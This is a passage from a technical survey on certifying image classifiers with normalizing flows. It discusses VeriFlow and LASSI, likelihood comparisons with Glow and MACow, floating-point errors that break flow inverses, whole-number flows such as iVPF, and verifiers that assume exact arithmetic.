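The directions of the codes fit the model much less well. Under the model, each latent number should be positive half the time, but only about half of the 784 numbers passed a test of this. The codes completely failed a second test, which checked whether they point evenly in all directions. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the regions contain about the right share of real zeros but probably also contain images unlike any in the data. A proof over such a region is still valid for the real zeros in it, but the verifier has more to prove and may fail because of an image that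 is not a zero.

They also compared VeriFlow with MACow, which they describe as the strongest earlier flow with constant scaling. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Dataset | MACow | VeriFlow |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros only | −1,720 | −2,321 |
| MNIST, all digits | −1,251 | −2,389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −848 | −1,387 |
| CIFAR-10 | −4,216 | −4,500 |

The architecture may not account for the whole difference, because MACow used a normal density over codes, while VeriFlow learned the distribution of the norm. In the earlier tests, changing only this density improved the figure for all MNIST digits from −1,679 with a normal density to −1,880 with a Laplace density and −2,013 with a density that has a log-normal norm. MACow also needed a learning rate 100 times lower to train stably.

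Glow appears to fit images much better than either. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small Glow that needed 3.46 bits per colour value to describe CIFAR-10 test images and 1.26 bits for MNIST, compared with 8 bits uncompressed. VeriFlow's figures correspond to about 5.9 and 3.6 bits if they use natural logarithms and pixel values from 0 to 1. Part of the gap may come from model size and training, since Abu Zaid and colleagues trained these flows on a laptop. They reported no verification on CIFAR-10.

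### What constant scaling costs

Larger networks may be unable to close the whole gap. In one dimension, a continuous map that scales all lengths equally is a straight line, so a Laplace density over codes can produce only rescaled and shifted Laplace densities. In more dimensions, the map can bend, but stretching in one direction requires matching compression in the others.

*On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some data distributions, every flow with constant scaling and a standard normal density over codes stays at least a fixed distance from the true distribution, measured by the KL divergence that training minimizes. The paper also proves that affine coupling flows can approximate any distribution that meets mild conditions, but under a different measure of convergence.

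With a continuous flow that has constant scaling, the image density also has exactly as many peaks as the density over codes. If the data form two separate clusters and the code density has one peak, the flow has to join the clusters with a thin bridge of fairly high density. If the flow was trained on several kinds of object, the images in the bridge may look like none of them. A verifier searching the high-density region would have to check those images as well.

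Draxler and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of the code's distance from the centre, which VeriFlow does for its own norms. They also suggest a code density with several peaks, which could remove the bridges. However, the high-density region would then generally no longer be a single ball, so the verifier would need a more complicated description of it.

The restriction can be harmless or even helpful in other tasks. In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) replaced affine coupling with additive coupling in three systems that look for defects in photographs of manufactured goods. They measured how often each system gives a defective item a higher anomaly score than a good one. On one standard dataset, this rose from 72.5 to 90.8 percent for CFlow and from 92.7 to 94.5 percent for U-Flow, but barely changed for FastFlow (91.3 to 91.0 percent). Results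 also varied less between training runs. However, these flows model features from a pretrained network, so the results do not show that additive coupling can model raw photographs well.

### High density does not make an image typical

In high dimensions, a high-density region can extend far beyond the codes of real images. With 100 latent numbers and a Laplace density, even the top 1 percent region has an ℓ1 radius of about 78, so it includes a code with one number equal to 78 and all the others zero. The largest number in a random code averages about 5. In the earlier VeriFlow tests, verifiers tended to return extreme codes like this as counterexamples, and these often decoded to unnatural images.

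The log-normal density used in VeriFlow's tests reduces this problem for small regions. Half of its codes have a norm below 2.7, and the top 1 percent region has a radius of about 0.85, so its corners are relatively closer to the centre than with the Laplace density. The advantage disappears for large regions, because the 90 percent region has a radius of about 5.2, almost twice the median norm, whereas the Laplace density's 90 percent radius is only about 13 percent above its median.

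A flow may also assign high density to images of a kind it was not trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Encoding the house numbers took 2.39 bits per colour value, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images, and fewer bits mean higher density. A Glow trained on clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing.

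Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow still assigned higher densities to the house numbers when they trained a version with additive coupling and constant scaling, so the effect does not depend on a varying volume term. That term had seemed responsible because the house numbers' codes had slightly lower densities than those of the CIFAR-10 images. When the volume term is constant, a higher image density means a code closer to the centre, so house numbers would tend to pass a membership test designed to accept animals and vehicles. The certificate would still be true of them, but passing the test would not show that they resemble the training images.

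Better training cannot fully solve this, because density depends on how the image is represented. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible change of representation can make the density uniform or reverse the ranking of chosen points, even if the model is perfect. Suppose an image is a single brightness value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a camera stores the square of the brightness, the densest 50 percent region contains the darker half of the images. If it stores the square root, the region contains the brighter half. The scenes and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but a certificate for the "most likely" half would cover entirely different images.

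## When the exact inverse fails on a computer

LASSI's theorem and VeriFlow's membership test assume that a flow's encoder and decoder undo each other exactly. This is true in real arithmetic, where numbers can have unlimited digits. But computers usually run neural networks on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so they round the result of every operation. The rounding error is often too small to matter, but some flows magnify it until the decoder returns a different image or fails to return one.

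### How a rounding error grows

Suppose rounding changes the code of a photograph x from E(x) to E(x) + δ. Even a decoder that makes no errors of its own can then return an image as far from x as

K‖δ‖,

where K is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances. Rounding inside the decoder adds to this.

A decoder has to stretch whatever the encoder squeezed. Behrmann and colleagues give the example of an affine coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After nine such layers, the starting values 1 and 0.5 are only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Both are then close to 0.137, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer will normally store them as the same number, and no decoder can reliably recover the starting value from it. An additive layer doesn't squeeze the number, and its error stayed small in the same test.

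Most layers squeeze far less than this, but a deep flow has many layers. In Kingma and Dhariwal's face model, small stretches at each step could again multiply to about 90 million, this time in the decoder. A rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the largest possible for a 32-bit number between 1 and 2, could grow to about 5, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

Training makes this worst case less likely, because the determinant term in the loss penalizes the encoder for squeezing images. But Behrmann and colleagues point out that the loss acts only on the training images, so the flow may still be unstable elsewhere.

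### Images that Glow could not return

Behrmann and colleagues used a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to encode and decode images from eight collections. They did the same with a Residual Flow, another kind of invertible network. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction. An infinite error means a number grew too large for the computer to store.

| Images | Glow, infinite error (%) | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
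|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0 | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0 | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9 | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100 | none left | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | none left | 0.0072 |
| Random extreme values | 100 | none left | 0.0019 |

Glow was very accurate on the kind of image it was trained on and on house numbers, but it failed completely on a quarter of the photographs of places, even though these are ordinary pictures. In theory, Glow can encode any photograph without loss, but on a computer this may not hold for photographs unlike its training images.

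LASSI's test photographs come from the same collection as Glow's training images, which favours accurate inversion. But LASSI's proof also requires the inverse to hold at every edited image on the segment, and the inverse can fail on generated images too. When Behrmann and colleagues decoded random codes with an affine flow partway through training on celebrity faces, several of the resulting images had undefined pixels.

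Behrmann and colleagues also found failures very close to training images. These flows were trained on faces with 32 levels per colour, plus random noise smaller than one level. The researchers searched within that noise for the version of a face that each flow reconstructed worst. For both affine flows they tested, they found an image that looked the same as the original but whose reconstruction broke down. So a low average error on test photographs doesn't guarantee that the inverse works for any particular photograph.

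### Making the inverse more stable

One of those affine flows already had a partial remedy. Its coupling layers could multiply a number only by factors between 0.5 and 1, instead of between 0 and 1, so undoing the multiplication could at most double an error. Unlike the standard affine flow, a flow of this kind trained on CIFAR-10 decoded random codes without trouble, but the search for bad inputs still found some.

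Each layer of an additive flow has a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Behrmann and colleagues found that these flows were stable when trained by maximum likelihood, but their inverses exploded when the only training signal came from a second network, as in a GAN.

A Residual Flow never broke down in these tests. Each of its layers computes y = x + g(x), where g always reduces distances. To undo the layer, the decoder starts from a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x), which converges to the right answer. In the search for bad inputs, five repetitions left visible errors, which disappeared when the decoder ran until it converged. The theoretical guarantee is loose. If g multiplies distances by at most 0.98, the inverse of one layer can still stretch them by up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

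Invertible networks trained for other tasks lack the stabilizing effect of the flow loss. Behrmann and colleagues trained an affine invertible network to classify CIFAR-10 images, and it squeezed one direction by a factor of about 500 billion. When they penalized both the network and its inverse for large changes in output when the input moves slightly, the reconstruction error fell from infinity to 0.00096, and accuracy rose from 89.1 to 89.5 percent. Adding the flow loss with a small weight instead worked about as well. Either remedy might help with Hanspal and Lomuscio's encoding head, which is also not trained as a flow.

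### Good statistics from a bad inverse

A flow with a poor inverse can still be useful for statistics. Xu and Campbell (*Embracing the chaos*, 2023) studied flows that approximate probability distributions, some with thousands of layers. They compared ordinary 64-bit calculations with 2,048-bit ones, which they treated as exact. The error grew exponentially with the number of layers, and in two examples it became as large as the distribution itself within 100 layers. The flows' samples and densities still remained accurate.

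Xu and Campbell explain this by a property called shadowing. The computed values may move far from the exact values for the starting point x, but they often stay close to the exact values for a slightly different starting point s. Replacing x with s barely affects an average over many samples.

Rounding error can affect a certificate, which concerns one photograph, x. The computed code of x may be close to the exact code of a neighbouring image s, so a small region around the computed code may contain E(s) but not E(x). The certificate would then cover an image very similar to the photograph but not the photograph itself, which is the problem that an invertible generator was supposed to solve. Xu and Campbell provide a procedure for estimating the distance between the computed values and the exact values for s, and found that it was usually not much larger than the rounding error of a single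 layer.

### What 8-bit pixels change

Most photographs store each colour value as one of 256 levels. If encoding and decoding change every value by less than half a level (1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1), rounding to the nearest level restores the photograph exactly.

Glow's average error on CIFAR-10 is well within this limit. In an image with an ℓ2 error of 0.000063, no single value can be off by more than that, which is about a thirtieth of half a level. On Tiny ImageNet, an image with the average error of 0.16 has at least one value off by 0.0029 or more, so rounding cannot restore it.

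Even when rounding restores the photograph, the certificate may not cover it, because the verifier's proof applies only to the decoder's unrounded output. Adding a pixel margin of 1/510 around each decoded image extends the proof to the rounded photograph. This margin is half the radius in the competition's photograph benchmark, so it is small by the standards of pixel-ball certification.

No margin is needed if the certified region extends in every latent direction by more than the encoding error. The region then contains the exact code E(x), and the exact decoder maps that code to x. Errors in the computed decoder don't affect this, because it only produces pictures for people to look at. The argument fails for a segment, since almost any encoding error moves the code off the line.

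LASSI's edited images usually have pixel values that fall between levels, so saving them requires rounding. In the two-pixel flow from the discussion of Glow, the photograph (1, 0.4) has the code (1, −0.6). Along the segment where both latent numbers fall by the same amount, a step of 0.01 gives the code (0.99, −0.61) and the image (0.99, 0.38). Saving this image with 256 levels changes it to about (0.988, 0.380), which encodes to (0.988, −0.608). This code is off the segment, which passes through (0.988, −0.612). LASSI's theorem covers the image before it is saved, but its model would receive the saved image.

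A flow trained on the exact 256 levels could raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density on them. Developers therefore usually add uniform noise one level wide during training, which spreads each value over the gap to the next. The inverse doesn't need this noise, so a certifier should encode the photograph without it. Otherwise, the certified region is centred on a slightly different image.

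### Flows that work with whole numbers

Rounding errors can be avoided altogether by designing the flow for numbers that a computer stores exactly. A whole-number version of an additive coupling layer rounds the amount it adds:

u′ = u + round(m(v)).

If u is a whole number, subtracting round(m(v)) recovers it exactly.

Lossless image compression needs this kind of flow because a single wrong pixel would be a failure. *iVPF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to layers that also multiply, provided that the factors in each layer have a product of 1. It keeps the remainder of each division and passes it on to the next.

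In their example, the input is 40, 50 and 60, the factors are 8/6, 6/11 and 11/8, and the starting remainder is 3. The layer computes

8 × 40 + 3 = 323 = 6 × 53 + 5,

6 × 50 + 5 = 305 = 11 × 27 + 8,

11 × 60 + 8 = 668 = 8 × 83 + 4.

The output is 53, 27 and 83, with a final remainder of 4. To undo the layer, the decoder starts with the last value, computes 8 × 83 + 4 = 668 and divides by 11, which gives 60 with a remainder of 8. It then recovers 50 and 40 in the same way. The final remainder has to be stored with the code because the decoder needs it for the first step.

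The factors have to multiply to 1 because a layer that shrinks volume maps a region to one with fewer grid points, so two inputs must share an output. Zhang and colleagues prove that a flow that shrinks volume anywhere cannot pair grid points one to one if the grid is fine enough.

iVPF was built for compression, and none of the certification systems described so far uses a whole-number flow. Such a flow would return every 8-bit photograph exactly, however large the flow's Lipschitz constants were. But its decoder jumps wherever a value rounds differently, so a verifier would have to allow for half a grid step in either direction at every rounding. The encoder and decoder also have to compute exactly the same m(v). If they run on different hardware, a value near the halfway point between two whole numbers could round up on one machine and down on the other.

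VeriFlow's coupling layers are additive, so they could be adapted in this way, although the affine layers between them would need separate treatment.

### Recent flows give up the pixel-level inverse

Flows now generate much better images than Glow did, but the improvements make them less suitable for certification. TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced, needs 2.99 bits per colour value to describe 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, compared with 3.81 for Glow. It cuts an image into patches and processes them in order with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each patch xᵢ becomes

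zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)·exp(−αᵢ),

where μᵢ and αᵢ depend only on earlier patches. The decoder recovers the patches in the same order, so it has already computed everything it needs to undo the next one. In real arithmetic, this inverse is exact.

TarFlow generates good images only if it is trained with more noise than usual. With uniform noise one pixel level wide, Zhai and colleagues had "constant numerical issues" when generating images and got no sensible output. They suspect that so little noise forces the flow to stretch a very narrow distribution into a broad one. They instead used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly six of the 256 pixel levels.

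The flow then generates noisy images, so Zhai and colleagues added a denoising step after the decoder. It replaces the decoded image y with

y + σ²∇log p(y),

where σ is the noise level and the gradient points towards images of higher density. This step is not part of the inverse, and it would change the photograph too, unless the gradient happened to be zero there. A certifier could omit it and keep the exact inverse, but would then be certifying variations from a decoder trained to produce noisy images.

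TarFlow is also unsuitable for exact verifiers, because it multiplies together quantities that vary with the input. Zhai and colleagues tried removing the scaling αᵢ, so that the flow only adds, as VeriFlow's coupling layers do, but FID rose from 5.7 to 51.0 (lower is better). Even this version would be hard to verify exactly, because transformers multiply varying quantities internally.

*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has no exact pixel-level inverse because it first compresses the photograph with a pretrained autoencoder, which turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid. The flow operates on this grid and can be inverted, but the autoencoder reconstructs the photograph only approximately, x ≈ D(E(x)). Gu and colleagues also add noise to the compressed image and retrain the decoder to remove it. Certificates based on STARFlow would therefore have the same gap between photograph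 and reconstruction as ApproxLine's.

*Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) replaces the exact inverse with a separately trained network that also removes noise. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps TarFlow's likelihood training but adds several rounds of denoising after the decoder, for images of up to 256 × 256 pixels. Numerical instability remains a problem for flows in general, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) lists it among the obstacles to using them for image generation.

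### Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic

Even if the flow's inverse works perfectly, the certificate can be wrong about the classifier, because most verifiers analyse a network in real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, but in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. They hid a similar sum in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was right on 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The outputs of other networks depended on the order in which the computer added numbers, which can vary with the hardware and with how many images it processes at once.

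Each of the eight verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four tests. In one of the networks where every verifier missed it, the behaviour never appeared in the eight computing environments tried, although adding the numbers in a different order would trigger it.

An attacker designed those networks, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases with the formally verified certifier of Tobler, Syeda and Murray. For three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. A search of 8-bit test images at the usual radii found no errors.

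Murray then added very large constants to one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted their effect in the next. This barely changes the network in real arithmetic, and its test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But the large numbers caused large rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

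These results suggest that rounding in a normally trained classifier is a minor risk for 8-bit photographs, unless the network comes from an untrusted source. The risk may be greater for LASSI, whose deployed model includes the Glow encoder, because the encoder's layers can magnify rounding errors much as Murray's constants did.

Murray's solution computes a limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the certified ball, and requires the correct label to win by that much more. This stricter requirement removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a higher-precision run restored most of them. The method covers ordinary feed-forward networks with activations such as ReLU, which a computer evaluates without rounding. It would have to be extended to handle Glow's exponentials.

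Tools that analyse the program code directly are not yet a practical alternative. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 small programs taken from neural networks. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent.

Rounding also complicates the neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware. The organizers accepted small violations of the stated limits, but this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly and ran them all with the same software version. They say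 this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

### Checking a single photograph

Anyone certifying a photograph with a flow can first encode it, decode the result and compare the two images. This check takes two passes through the network and would have caught every failure in the table above. If the decoded image has undefined pixels or errors of more than half a level, the photograph should not get a certificate that relies on the inverse.

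A photograph can pass this check even if its computed code is inaccurate. If the computer makes the same error in an additive layer's m(v) when encoding and decoding, the error cancels and the photograph comes back almost perfectly.

Interval arithmetic can bound the error in the latent code, as long as the computer always rounds the limits outwards. If all the resulting ranges lie inside the certified region, so does the exact code E(x), which the exact decoder maps to the photograph. If the ranges are too wide, repeating the calculation with more digits narrows them, which is practical because it involves only one image. For a certificate along a segment, the certifier can widen the segment enough to include the ranges, but the verifier must then handle small variations in every latent direction.

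For a pixel classifier, the remaining step is to use a verifier that accounts for rounding in the classifier itself. Szász and colleagues argue that this is feasible only if the verifier is given the precision, rounding rules and order of operations on the machine that will run the network.

LASSI needs more than this because its model encodes every image it receives. The error bound would have to hold for every edited image on the segment as well as for the photograph, and the proof would have to cover codes that fall slightly off the line. LASSI would therefore also have to add noise in the other latent directions.
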